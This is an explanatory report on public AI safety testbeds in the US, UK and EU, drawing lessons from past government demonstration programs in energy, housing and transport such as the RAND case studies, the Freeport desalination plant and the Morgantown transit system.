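# Public AI safety testbeds: lessons from government demonstration programs in energy and transport

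## Demonstration programs and public AI testbeds

A demonstration program is a government effort to run a new technology at close to full scale and in close to normal use before the technology is common. Governments have paid for such trials of nuclear reactors, carbon capture plants, automated transit systems and airbags, sometimes to find out whether the technology works and sometimes to persuade others to buy it. Since 2023, several governments have also set up public AI testbeds, which are publicly funded facilities or programs that test AI systems under controlled or realistic conditions. The best known belong to AI evaluation institutes, government bodies that test advanced AI models and develop ways to measure them. These institutes are only a few years old, but the energy and transport programs go back decades, and researchers have had time to work out which of those programs produced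 useful lessons.

### What counts as a demonstration

By 1978 the US government was spending more than $1 billion a year on demonstrations of social programs as well as hardware, and Congress needed a way to judge proposals for new ones. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical matters, asked RAND, a nonprofit research organization, to study the question. The resulting OTA report, *The Role of Demonstrations in Federal R&D Policy* (Glennan, Hederman and colleagues, 1978), defines a demonstration as a project in which somebody operates an innovation "at or near full scale in a realistic environment" to formulate national policy, promote the use of the innovation, or both.

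Demonstrations meant to inform policy and those meant to promote a technology have different audiences. Policy demonstrations are for federal officials who have a decision to make. The Refan program, for instance, worked on quieter commercial jets so that the Federal Aviation Administration could make better-informed noise rules. Promotional demonstrations, such as the federal solar heating projects, are for whoever controls the spread of the technology, and they succeed through diffusion, meaning that users beyond the demonstration site take up the technology. Other writers call the two types experimental and exemplary demonstrations, respectively. Many projects try to be both.

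Demonstrations differ from most other tests in scale and setting. Laboratory tests run a process at small scale and in isolation, and component tests run one part, such as a valve or a sensor, without the system around it. Pilot plants and field tests are closer to demonstrations, but they also run at reduced scale, to check technical feasibility and get early cost estimates.

A full-scale test at a test-bed facility resembles a demonstration, but engineers can run the whole machine without the pressure of serving customers. Glennan and colleagues recommend considering such a test for any technology that is not yet well in hand. Their example is a desalination plant at Freeport, Texas, which ran as a demonstration while engineers were still developing the process. The engineers' work improved the plant but repeatedly interrupted it. Potential buyers took the interruptions as a sign of unreliability,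 and the process did not spread.

A subsidy buys output or helps a particular place, and nobody has to learn anything from it. The RAND researchers suggest the label "subsidized local development" for projects that help one community with a local problem and that nobody expects others to copy. Few of those projects outlasted their federal funding. In their account, a demonstration has to produce information that informs someone's decision. If a plant would run the same way and lead to the same choices regardless of its results, its funding is a subsidy, whatever the program is called.

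Much of what AI evaluation institutes do falls outside the OTA definition. One example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the testing company Scale AI built with the US government's evaluation center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale ran about 30 leading models on it. They typically got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Models that identified a question as having both harmful and harmless uses still answered it most of the time. In the vocabulary of 1978, DualChem is a test bed, because it tests the real models at full scale but only on a question paper, with no would-be poisoner and no laboratory. The result is therefore good evidence about the models' chemistry knowledge and when they refuse, but much weaker evidence about what a person could do with their help.

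### Why governments pay

A firm that builds the first plant of a new kind captures only part of the value of what it learns, because rivals can watch what breaks, hire its engineers and build a better second plant. It therefore invests less than would be worthwhile for society as a whole. The first plant is also usually the most expensive, because nobody has yet worked out how to build one cheaply, and the project is too big for a research grant and too risky for a bank. People in energy policy call this stage the "valley of death", where a technology that works in the laboratory runs out of money before anyone has proved it commercially. Public demonstration money is meant to get technologies through this stage.

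The argument for demonstrations is easy to overuse. Glennan and colleagues point out that private partners' refusal to carry a substantial share of the cost is evidence against a demonstration. The uncertainties may be too great, which would make a demonstration premature, or the innovation may be uneconomic, in which case more information will not help. Demonstrations also cannot remove barriers that have nothing to do with missing knowledge. At the time of the first US power reactor demonstrations, electric utilities could not get liability insurance against nuclear accidents. Congress dealt with that by passing the Price-Anderson Act, which limited the damages that victims could claim.

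The argument about the costly first plant mostly doesn't apply to AI. The leading developers build very large models with private money and sell them to the public without waiting for a government to go first. Independent knowledge about safety is scarcer. Before the British government began its own tests in 2023, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), such testing was possible only inside companies that had a market incentive to proceed whatever the tests found. A developer also gains little from publishing the flaws of its own product, and its competitors benefit if it publishes a good method for finding them. The argument for a public AI testbed is therefore that government should pay for this information. A testbed that mainly helped developers win customers would be hard to defend, since they are winning customers already.

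### Safety knowledge, promotion and lock-in

Usable safety knowledge means results that someone outside the project can check and use to decide whether and how a technology may operate. Refan is a modest example from aviation, because noise is a milder harm than a crash, but a regulator with a pending decision could use its engineering results. The UK institute often does not disclose its evaluation results, and it told TIME that this was for security and intellectual-property reasons. The knowledge may be excellent and the developer may act on it, but a hospital or a foreign regulator can do little to check or use it.

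Promotion means trying to spread a technology that its backers already believe in. The federal solar heating projects were promotion, since they were judged by whether other people installed solar heating. This is a legitimate aim, but it changes what a bad result means. A house that stays cold embarrasses a promotional program, although the same result would count as a finding in a test.

Lock-in occurs when an early design choice persists because switching has become costly, even if another design is better. The usual example is the light-water reactor, which the US Navy chose for its submarines. Civilian builders inherited the Navy's experience and suppliers, which gave light-water reactors a head start over gas-cooled and heavy-water designs.

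### The main public AI testbeds in December 2026

| Testbed | Founded | Parent body | Money or staff | What it tests | Legal powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) | 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce | About a tenth of the UK institute's budget in January 2025, by TIME's estimate | US and foreign models, for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks and for hidden backdoors | None over developers; voluntary agreements |
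| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) | £100 million by January 2025; a further £120 million announced in October 2026 | Advanced models, often before release, for help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks and for loss of human control | None; it is not a regulator |
| EU testing and experimentation facilities | 2023 | European Commission and member states | Joint EU and national funding | AI products for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities | None; firms come by choice |
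| EU regulatory sandboxes | Under the AI Act of 2024 | National authorities | Varies by country | Products still in development, under a regulator's eye | Supervisors can suspend a trial |
| International network of institutes | 2024 | None; national institutes are the members | Members' own staff | Shared methods and joint exercises | None |

The American center has changed its name twice. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and partners that the center would stay inside NIST, the federal measurement agency. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as set out in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence*, and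 CAISI became CAISSI. Documents from before that autumn call the same body CAISI.

The center's duties include both testing and promotion. NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists leading unclassified evaluations of models that may threaten national security. It also lists guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards". One small center therefore serves both purposes in the OTA definition. A foreign government reading a CAISSI assessment of a Chinese model, such as its 2026 assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, has some reason to ask whether testing or promotion came first.

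Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the center is doing. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), described it as tiny, with no permanent leader, and reported that it had stopped publishing its research. Another version of the story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), reported that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center still publishes on method, however. Two weeks later, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that it was seeking public comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift, the extra help that a model gives people beyond what they already know. It remains worth watching whether the center publishes findings about particular models.

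The British institute is bigger and better established. It grew out of a task force that the government modeled on its COVID-19 vaccine unit, and by January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before their public launch. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million for the institute, more than all the early funding that TIME reported, but gives no period for spending it. At the end of November 2026, the institute's website still listed it as part of DSIT, although the House of Commons committee for this area now scrutinizes a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

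The UK's AI Security Institute has funding but no statutory powers to access AI models. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published in November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed this as the second of ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. Under a voluntary system, the committee wrote, a company may withhold a new model from the institute until launch, not report an incident, or carry on as before when the institute disagrees with it about a model's safety. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the prime minister at the end of that month in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The institute's view, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), is that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that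 there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

The European Union's testbeds come closer to demonstrations in the 1978 sense. Its testing and experimentation facilities let a company try a product, such as a farm robot, in a working or near-working setting before selling it. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm try out a product under a regulator's supervision, usually with some rules relaxed or clarified. The AI Act, the EU's main AI law, as adopted in 2024 gave each member state until August 2026 to have at least one sandbox in operation, though EU lawmakers have since reopened parts of the Act's timetable. The supervising authority can suspend a trial if a serious risk can't be adequately reduced, and firms are shielded from fines under the Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. These powers apply to firms that volunteered,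 and usually to products built for one job. As a regulator, the European Commission can also request access to the general-purpose models that the British and American institutes test, and run its own evaluations. In Britain, the Treasury's October package pays for scoping a sandbox for AI agents in cyber defense.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, as it is now called, links the national institutes. NIST announced that the network had published, under that name, a list of key practices and open questions in measuring AI systems. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten countries besides Britain, including France and Japan, have set up similar organizations, often with British help. The network cannot order anyone to do anything. Software may be the most concrete thing its members share,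 since several national institutes already run their tests on Inspect, the open-source tool that the British institute released in 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who write in a personal capacity and want a larger role for the institute, would like Inspect to become the industry standard. A common tool makes results easier to compare, but a flaw in it would affect several countries' results at once, which is a small, early case of lock-in.

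### How an AI model differs from a power plant

A power plant stays in one place and changes slowly, so a careful report on its third year of operation still describes roughly the same plant in its tenth. An AI model is a file, so its developer can serve copies to millions of people on the day of release and replace it with an altered version a few weeks later. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable computers can copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Closed models, whose weights stay private, do not keep their lead for long. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

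Sponsors of demonstrations ordinarily worry that nobody will copy them, which is what happened with the Freeport plant. With an AI model, the worry is that copies can spread well before testing is done, without any effort by a sponsor. A test result applies to one version of one model with one set of safeguards, and it starts to become outdated as soon as the developer changes any of them. Any fault in the model also spreads with its copies, whereas a fault in a single demonstration plant stays on its site.

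The other difference is that AI developers control access to their models. A government that pays for a demonstration plant can require access for its inspectors in the contract, but AI developers paid for their models themselves and run them on computers they own or rent. In 2023 British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak obtained a promise of "early or priority access" from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his officials then asked for the models' weights. The companies refused. The government dropped the request because it could do the tests it wanted through a chat interface, and officials conceded among themselves that asking had been a mistake.

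Other governments can also interfere with that access. Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the British testers until US agencies had reviewed them. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Britain had no law it could invoke in the meantime. The US government's 2026 testing framework is also voluntary, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the White House had not published it.

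Open-weight models are the exception, because any institute can download and test them without permission. By then everyone else can download them too, and the developer cannot recall the copies, however bad the test results are.

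## How past demonstration programs turned out

Few studies have compared large numbers of demonstrations. Most of them cover American projects, and they usually count a demonstration as a success if the technology spread afterwards. By that measure the record is poor. In the best-known study, fewer than a third of the projects led to much diffusion. The studies contain less about what people learned from the projects, which matters more for a safety testbed than diffusion does.

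### RAND's 24 projects

In the 1970s the US Department of Commerce hired RAND to write guidelines for planning, running and evaluating demonstrations. *Analysis of Federally Funded Demonstration Projects* (Baer, Johnson and Merrow, 1976) compared 24 projects funded by 13 federal agencies. The projects had little in common apart from the federal money. The companion case studies (Baer, Conover and colleagues, 1976) include a nuclear-powered ship, a hydraulic artificial knee, garbage trucks with mechanical arms, a computer that helped read electrocardiograms, and a factory making protein concentrate from fish.

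A demonstration can succeed at its own site, which analysts of these cases call application success, and still win no users elsewhere. Seven of the 24 projects led to significant diffusion, and at least five clearly failed. The projects that spread tended to share six traits:

1. The technology was well in hand, meaning that engineers had solved the main technical problems before the demonstration began.
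2. Nonfederal partners shared the cost and the risk. All seven diffusion successes had such partners, while projects that ran entirely on federal money led to little or no diffusion.
3. The idea came from a private firm or a local public agency, and not from Washington.
4. An industry already existed that could make and buy the product.
5. Potential manufacturers, buyers and regulators took part in planning and running the project.
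6. Nobody outside the project imposed a tight deadline.

Baer and colleagues concluded that demonstrations are useful only in a narrow range of situations. Diffusion depended on whether buyers wanted the technology, and demonstrations did little to remove institutional barriers. Large projects with heavy federal funding were especially prone to difficulty. On-site management was generally effective, and the researchers did not think programs had serious trouble spreading information about their results. If they were right, most of the problems began before the site opened, with the choice of technology and the terms of government involvement.

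### How much credit the government deserves

Seven successes would be a fair return if the government had caused them. The Energy Research and Development Administration, then the federal energy research agency, set up a task force to examine whether it had. Robert Charpie, president of the Cabot Corporation, chaired the task force, and most of its members came from industry and finance. Its report, the U.S. Department of Energy's *Demonstration Project as a Procedure for Accelerating the Application of New Technology* (1978), reexamines 13 of the RAND cases and sorts them by how much market risk the adopter faced.

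| What the adopter had to change | Worked and spread | Worked but did not spread | Failed in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its production process only | Burning refuse in a power plant; Yankee reactor; Connecticut Yankee reactor; shipyard welding | None | Freeport desalination plant |
| Its process and its product | Mechanical garbage trucks in Scottsdale, Arizona | Billing Medicaid claims by telephone line | None |
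| Its process, with savings only at high volume | None | None | Operation Breakthrough (factory-built housing); Dial-a-Ride (door-to-door buses) |
| Everything, because the product or service was new | Hydraulic knee; computer-read electrocardiograms | None | Morgantown automated transit; fish protein concentrate |

Four of the five process-only innovations spread. For example, a utility that burns refuse along with its coal still sells the same electricity, so it doesn't have to persuade customers to accept a new product. Both innovations that needed high volume to pay off failed.

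The diffusion success rate rose from 29% (seven of 24 projects) to 54% (seven of 13) only because the task force left out 11 projects, none of which was a diffusion success. Anyone who quotes a success rate for demonstrations should therefore say which projects it includes.

The task force judged that at most three of the innovations needed federal help to spread: refuse burning, the hydraulic knee and the electrocardiogram system. Burning refuse stood to save the Union Electric Company of St. Louis fuel, but the company probably had safer and more profitable uses for its capital. Federal money made the project a higher priority for the company. The St. Louis project later closed for social and political reasons, while other places were adopting the process.

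Three more innovations, the Connecticut Yankee reactor, the shipyard welding and the Scottsdale trucks, might have spread without the government. The task force did not put the seventh, the earlier Yankee reactor, in either group. These classifications rest on guesses about what firms would otherwise have done, and the guesses are not always consistent. The task force lists shipyard welding among the innovations that might have happened anyway, but a few pages later it concludes that the shipbuilding industry was so resistant to innovation that a subsidy was necessary.

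In all five failures, the immediate cause was technological and the underlying cause was, in the task force's view, political. Pressure pushed the Freeport plant and the Morgantown transit system into public service before they were ready. Operation Breakthrough, a federal attempt to make housing cheaper by building it in factories, targeted the wrong cost. It went ahead even though Richard O'Neill, the editor of a housing magazine, had pointed out that the price of housing would fall by only 10 or 12 percent if the shell of a house cost nothing.

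The Dial-a-Ride service in Haddonfield, New Jersey, was built from scratch, although a researcher had advised the transit agency to start with existing taxi firms. A taxi-based service in Davenport, Iowa, cost between $3.60 and $4.90 per vehicle-hour, while other Dial-a-Ride services cost as much as $15.

The fish protein plant had trouble producing a good sample of its product, and the government seems never to have tested whether people would eat it.

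Private innovations usually fail for reasons other than technology. The task force cites a study of 200 innovations that faltered or failed, in which market difficulties accounted for 27.5% of cases and technology for only 11.5%. Private firms tend to keep their experiments in the laboratory until the technology works. The task force thought the government did the opposite, and that these disappointments might not have happened if agencies had run the projects as experiments.

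### 511 energy and industrial projects

The RAND cases are few and old, and their results are mixed. Nemet, Zipperer and Kraus (2018), in *The valley of death, the technology pork barrel, and public support*, built a much larger dataset of 511 demonstration projects to settle a conflict between two common pieces of advice. The "valley of death" argument favors public money for demonstrations, but Cohen and Noll (1991), in *The Technology Pork Barrel*, argued that political incentives push government technology projects toward overspending and poor performance. Hart (2017), in *Across the "Second Valley of Death"*, found a somewhat more encouraging record in 53 more recent energy projects.

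The dataset covers nine technology areas: solar thermal electricity, nuclear power, wind power, carbon capture in power plants, carbon capture in industry, steel, cement, synthetic fuels and cellulosic biofuels. For each project, the researchers coded the timing, motivation, scale and share of public funding, among other things. The failures they discuss are mostly cancellations, so "failure" here means something different from RAND's use of the word.

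The public share of the cost varied widely, even among projects that used the same technology. In *Public support for low-carbon demonstrations* (Nemet, 2023), the private share appeared to fall both over time and over successive projects, but neither trend was significantly different from zero. Sponsors therefore can't take a standard percentage from these data, or evidence that private partners reliably pay more of the cost as a technology matures.

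The finding on scale is clearer. *Decisionmaking for Demonstration Projects* (Bergman, Krupnick and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the same dataset, reports that nuclear power needed about 15 years of demonstrations to reach small commercial plants and another 10 to reach large ones. There were many small plants in the early years. Nemet concludes that a technology needs many demonstrations of increasing size, one after another, so that the builders of each plant can learn from the one before.

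Wang and colleagues tested this idea on carbon capture projects in a 2021 follow-up study. Larger plants were more likely to be terminated or put on hold. Each additional million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year of capacity was associated with a nearly 50% higher risk of failure. If that increase is proportional, a project with a 20% risk would go to nearly 30%. The result does not show that size itself caused the failures, since a large plant also needs more money, permits and years of political support.

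The European Union's NER 300 program shows a similar pattern. Its wind and solar projects succeeded, while its carbon capture projects never reached a final investment decision. According to *Demonstrating climate mitigation technologies* (2018), the program's design put large projects at a disadvantage, and EU climate policy created too small a market for them. Bergman and colleagues suggest that funders of early demonstrations should be wary of big jumps in size, though they note that larger plants are often cheaper per unit of output and that recent American energy laws seem to favor scale.

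Market prices also decided many outcomes. In *Structuring Public Support for Radical Low-Carbon Innovation in the Materials Sector*, Zipperer, Nemet and Neuhoff looked at an early version of the dataset, with just over 150 projects. Companies started many synthetic fuel projects when oil was expensive and cancelled them when the price fell, although several had finished on time and within budget.

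Nemet and colleagues ended with five recommendations for policymakers:

- Give priority to learning.
- Scale up step by step.
- Involve the private sector.
- Spread the knowledge widely.
- Make sure that demand for the product can survive bad market conditions.

Learning comes first on the list. The main motives in the early sample were learning and proving that a technology worked, while producing output and scaling up were secondary.

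### What one agency learned from 65 demonstrations

Unlike RAND and Nemet's group, the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, set out mainly to learn whether demonstrations had answered the questions they were meant to answer. GAO's *HUD Demonstration Programs* (1983) covers 65 demonstrations that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) ran between 1974 and 1981, to which it committed more than $874 million. The median cost was $586,000, but five projects cost more than $40 million each. Sixteen of the 65 demonstrated a technology, and the rest tried out new services or ways of running housing programs.

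HUD never evaluated 34 of the 65 projects. Going by the purposes its officials gave GAO, HUD evaluated seven of the ten projects that were mainly for producing information, 13 of the 24 that gave equal weight to information and promotion, and two of the nine that were mainly promotional. This suggests that programs meant to persuade are seldom evaluated. HUD also evaluated four of the 16 technological projects, though it collected engineering data on some of the others.

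GAO then examined six demonstrations closely. Four gave reasonably clear results, one did not, and one that was still running seemed unlikely to do so. The best one tested a cheaper way to build houses from ordinary materials. The contractor tested the components, then built a house in Maryland and compared its cost with an estimate for a conventional house of similar size. The new method cut typical construction costs by 12%, and HUD used the results to revise its standards for the houses it insured.

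Even so, some of the findings were out of date before the project ended. Part of the saving came from leaving less room for insulation, which looked reasonable in 1971 but no longer made sense by 1977 because energy prices had risen.

The worst of these programs was a HUD trial of counseling for first-time home buyers on low and moderate incomes. Congress wanted to know how many people needed the service and whether it was worth the cost. HUD did not address the first question, and too few people took part to answer the second. Participants in the individual sessions were supposed to get 14 hours of counseling but got an average of 2.2. The researchers thought it unfair to withhold help altogether, so they gave the comparison group an information package with most of the same content, which ruined the comparison. HUD should have expected the low turnout, because its own earlier research had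 found that voluntary counseling reached fewer than 3% of families who bought homes through subsidized programs.

In another project, HUD and two other departments helped ten cities coordinate their economic development grants. The evaluators documented new jobs and private investment, but nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from the demonstration, because there were no comparison cities and the Carter administration was promoting the same ideas across the country at the time.

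HUD used the results of three of the six demonstrations, mainly to revise its own rules or plan new projects. None of the six included a systematic check of whether its intended outside users had used the results. Some officials told GAO that such a check would be too difficult. RAND may have been right to be confident that information spread from the 24 projects it studied, but HUD had not checked whether the same was true of its demonstrations.

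### How far to trust these findings

None of these studies chose its cases at random. GAO picked its six cases to cover a range of types, costs and purposes, and required each to have enough documentation to study, which probably excluded the most chaotic programs. It warned that its list of 65 was likely missing small and older projects, and that its findings might not apply to other agencies. Nemet's dataset is much larger, but any dataset is less likely to include a project that was quietly abandoned at the planning stage than one that was built.

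RAND's six traits have a different weakness. They are correlations among very few successes, and six is a lot of traits to draw from seven cases. The traits also overlap, since a technology that already works will attract private partners more easily. And a technology is easier to judge "well in hand" once one knows that the plant ran.

Cost sharing, the trait people cite most, illustrates the problem. All seven diffusion successes had nonfederal partners, but a sponsor deciding whether to insist on a partner also needs to know how many of the other 17 projects had them. Firms put money into projects they expect to succeed, so their money may be a sign of a good project rather than a reason for its success. The Charpie task force likewise treated a firm's willingness to share the cost as a sign of probable success, and asked why the government should then pay anything. It answered that public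 money might still be needed to move a worthwhile project up the firm's list of priorities, as probably happened with Union Electric.

The biggest difficulty for anyone interested in safety is how success is measured. If the goal is diffusion, a demonstration that correctly shows a technology to be too expensive or too dangerous counts as a failure, while a technology that spreads counts as a success whether or not it was the safest choice. The Yankee plant, one of the first civilian pressurized light-water reactors, is counted as a success because many utilities later built reactors of that kind. That doesn't show how a gas-cooled design would have done with the same head start.

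### Commercial failure and safety lessons

A demonstration plant can fail commercially because of prices, demand or competitors and still teach engineers about safety. How much it teaches depends on what its operators measured and who can see the records. When the oil price fell, the case for building more synthetic fuel plants collapsed, but any good records that operators had kept of leaks and near misses at the finished plants were still just as useful to safety engineers.

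A technical failure can teach even more, because it shows where the design breaks. For demonstrations run as experiments, the task force considered a failure that leads to a better design a positive result. It thought "failure" might be too harsh a word even for its five disappointing cases, because they had produced some useful knowledge. Participants in the workshop that Bergman and colleagues describe also stressed how much sponsors can learn from failed projects. Bergman and colleagues think that what others learn from a demonstration can be much more valuable than the direct benefits of the plant.

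Funders do not necessarily choose projects for what other people can learn from them. The Department of Energy scored applications to its $8 billion hydrogen program on technical merit and impact, financial and market viability, the work plan, the team and benefits to the community. Learning by others counted only indirectly, through extra factors that officials could weigh when they chose the final portfolio.

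People can learn only so much from a failed project, because cancelled projects usually run for fewer hours and rare accidents take many hours to show up. A plant that closes after two years can reveal a lot about start-up problems but very little about a fault that occurs once in 50 years. Others also learn little from a plant if its owner keeps the data private. Even a commercial success can be nearly useless for safety if nobody evaluates it, and HUD did not evaluate most of its promotional projects.

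### What carries over to AI testbeds

The six traits predict whether a technology will sell, and AI models are already selling. A public AI testbed therefore has no reason to favor models with a strong industry behind them, or to treat a developer's financial contribution as a sign of a promising project. In safety testing, such a contribution raises the question of whether the testers are independent.

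Two of the traits probably do carry over, because the reasons behind them have nothing to do with sales. Tight deadlines leave too little time to find and fix faults, which should be as true of a week of testing before a model's release as it was of a transit system with an election coming. The advice to have the technology well in hand also applies, but to the test rather than the model. Testbed staff may well want to examine an unfinished model, but they should already know how to score its answers.

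The HUD findings apply to AI testbeds better than the others do, because they concern whether a trial answered its question. The counseling study's comparison group was spoiled, and uplift studies can have much the same problem. If people in the group without the model can use a search engine or a rival chatbot, the study compares two kinds of help. That may be the right comparison, but the researchers have to choose it in advance and say so.

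Timing is a harder problem for AI than it was for housing because developers replace their models so quickly. Nearly half of the HUD demonstrations took three to five years, and GAO advised agencies to start one only if the results would arrive while they were still needed. A long study of one AI model is likely to describe something few people still use. Long studies make more sense for questions that outlast a particular model, such as whether a type of safeguard holds up against determined users or whether a test predicts what people do outside the laboratory.

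GAO complained that nobody had followed up on the results. An AI evaluation institute could easily avoid this by asking the developer after each test what it had changed because of the findings, and checking again some months later. An institute that cannot publish the findings could still publish how often they led to a change.

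## Deciding whether to test a technology or promote it

Before choosing a site or setting a budget, the sponsor of a demonstration has to decide whether to test the technology or persuade people to use it. The choice affects how big the project should be, who should hear about it and who should run it. Several of the projects that disappointed the Charpie task force went wrong because their sponsors wanted to do both at once or never agreed on which to do.

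### Experimental and exemplary demonstrations

The task force thought people used the word "demonstration" so loosely that it was often unclear who was demonstrating what to whom. Its report, which the Department of Energy published, set out how an experimental demonstration, which tests a technology under working conditions, should differ from an exemplary one, which is meant to win over buyers, investors and regulators.

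| | Experimental | Exemplary |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The project's sponsors | Customers |
| Publicity | Low | High |
| Control | Careful measurement, with the experimenter in charge | Enough to be credible, with the audience taking part as much as possible |
| Setting | Only the conditions that bear on the question | Full normal operation |
| Scale | The smallest that gives the information | Close to real use |
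| Manager's attitude | Skeptical | Optimistic |
| Next step | Usually more development | Commercial use |

Most of these differences follow from whether a demonstration is meant to test a technology or promote it. A test may well disappoint, and low publicity keeps outsiders from treating an early disappointment as a verdict on the technology. A test also only needs to be big enough to settle the uncertainty in question, whereas a demonstration meant to promote a technology has to answer every doubt a buyer might raise.

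The task force thought the choice should depend mostly on how ready the technology is. If success is almost certain, a public demonstration is a safe way to persuade people. Otherwise, the technology may fail in front of the people its backers most want to convince.

The Office of Technology Assessment calls informative projects policy-formulating demonstrations and promotional projects policy-implementing demonstrations. In a policy-formulating demonstration, officials need to know whether a policy is workable, what effects it has and how it compares with the alternatives. In a policy-implementing demonstration, outside users care more about cost, reliability and whether the technology would work at their own site.

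Policy-formulating demonstrations are usually experiments and policy-implementing ones are usually examples, but there are exceptions. The Concorde supersonic airliner was already finished and famous when it flew into Dulles airport near Washington, but officials observed its landings and takeoffs to help set a noise standard. Governments can also have something to learn from testing an AI model that is already on sale.

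People involved in the same project may also disagree about its purpose. The funder may see it as a test, while the manager sees it as a chance to promote a technology that already works. If Congress does not state the purpose, the agency in charge can choose whichever suits it. It may promote a technology that Congress considers unproven, or keep testing one that Congress wanted people to use.

### Getting the technology well in hand

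RAND graded its 24 projects by how much technical uncertainty remained when they began. Uncertainty was high if nobody had built a prototype or run a field test, or if the technology had basic problems with no clear solution. It was medium if engineers had tested the technology only at a smaller scale, or were combining parts in a new way. Projects with high uncertainty led to little or no diffusion. All but one of the other projects led to at least some diffusion unless institutional problems prevented it.

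The exception was the Freeport desalination plant, which used a process previously run only in a pilot plant. Engineers had the process under control by the end of the project, but the stoppages had already put off potential buyers. The Office of Technology Assessment thought the buyers had misread the stoppages, while the Charpie task force treated the unreliable production as a real problem. Both may be right, since the plant did stop often and outside buyers could not easily tell whether the process was bad or just unfinished.

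For an unfinished process like Freeport's, a full-scale test at a testbed may also be quicker, cheaper and more decisive than a demonstration. The Office of Technology Assessment urged Congress not to press agencies to turn engineering tests into full-scale demonstrations. It expected such pressure anyway, because supporters want a commitment that is hard to reverse and developers habitually underestimate how much they do not know.

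Even a project that works can embarrass its sponsor if the public misunderstands its purpose. The Department of Energy task force cited the nuclear-powered ship Savannah, which Congress authorized in 1956, as a well-known example. No American nuclear merchant fleet followed it. The task force worried that many energy "demonstrations" of the 1970s were really large experiments, while Congress and the public expected them to lead immediately to commercial use.

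### The Morgantown transit system

In 1967 Samy Elias, an engineering professor at West Virginia University, proposed a system of automated cars on their own track to link the university's campuses in Morgantown, where traffic between classes jammed the streets. Federal officials saw little merit in the idea. Its prospects improved in 1969, according to *Federal Research and Demonstrations in New Transit Technology*, a May 1975 case study by the Congressional Research Service. The university's new president, James Harlow, was the brother of a senior adviser to President Nixon, and the local congressman chaired an important House committee. They helped arrange a meeting with the new transportation secretary, John Volpe, who wanted visible results from a research program that Congress had criticized for having none. His department soon approved a feasibility study.

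In August 1970 the university applied for money to build the system and warned that its cost estimate was preliminary. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration, the federal transit agency, took over management of the project to make it more useful to other cities. Federal officials promised a working system by October 1972, just before the presidential election.

| Date | Figure | What it covered | Cost |
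|---|---|---|---|
| August 1970 | University's estimate | 6 stations, 100 vehicles | $18 million |
| March 1971 | Estimate by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the first project manager | 6 stations, 100 vehicles | $37.4 million |
| February 1972 | Estimate by Boeing, which had replaced the laboratory | 3 stations, 5 vehicles | $36.9 million |
| June 1973 | Actual cost | 3 stations, 5 vehicles | $40.4 million |
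| 1973 | Ceiling for the whole first phase | 3 stations, 45 vehicles | $64.3 million |

The deadline forced the contractors to design and build at the same time. According to Morgantown Magazine's *The PRT Is Coming Back Around*, engineers designed the track before they knew what the cars would weigh, so they made it far stronger and more expensive than necessary. The track accounted for about 40% of the project's cost. The schedule also left no time for the usual component tests before manufacture, and engineers had to find many of the faults on site.

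The transit agency later told Congress that it had confused two objectives, building a system for one university and developing a general design for any city. The general design had to allow for other climates, different vehicle sizes and growing numbers of passengers, all of which added to the cost.

The dedication went ahead on October 24, 1972, two weeks before the election. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration reported that the president's daughter, Tricia Nixon Cox, hailed the system as a symbol of the effort to meet students' needs. Guests could ride only between one station and the maintenance building.

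The confusion about purpose then turned into an open dispute. The agency considered its research essentially complete with three stations. The university wanted a transit system, and three stations did not reach its medical center or its sports arena. Under the contract, the university could ask the government to remove a system that did not meet the intended specifications. In 1974 the agency's head, Frank Herringer, told Congress that it would be better to spend $7 million on demolition than $50 million on an extension that could not be justified. Harlow told *The New York Times* that the university was quite willing to have the system removed, since all the university had was "a test track for some hardware". The agency and the university compromised in the spring of 1975. The system opened to passengers that October and had five stations by July 1979.

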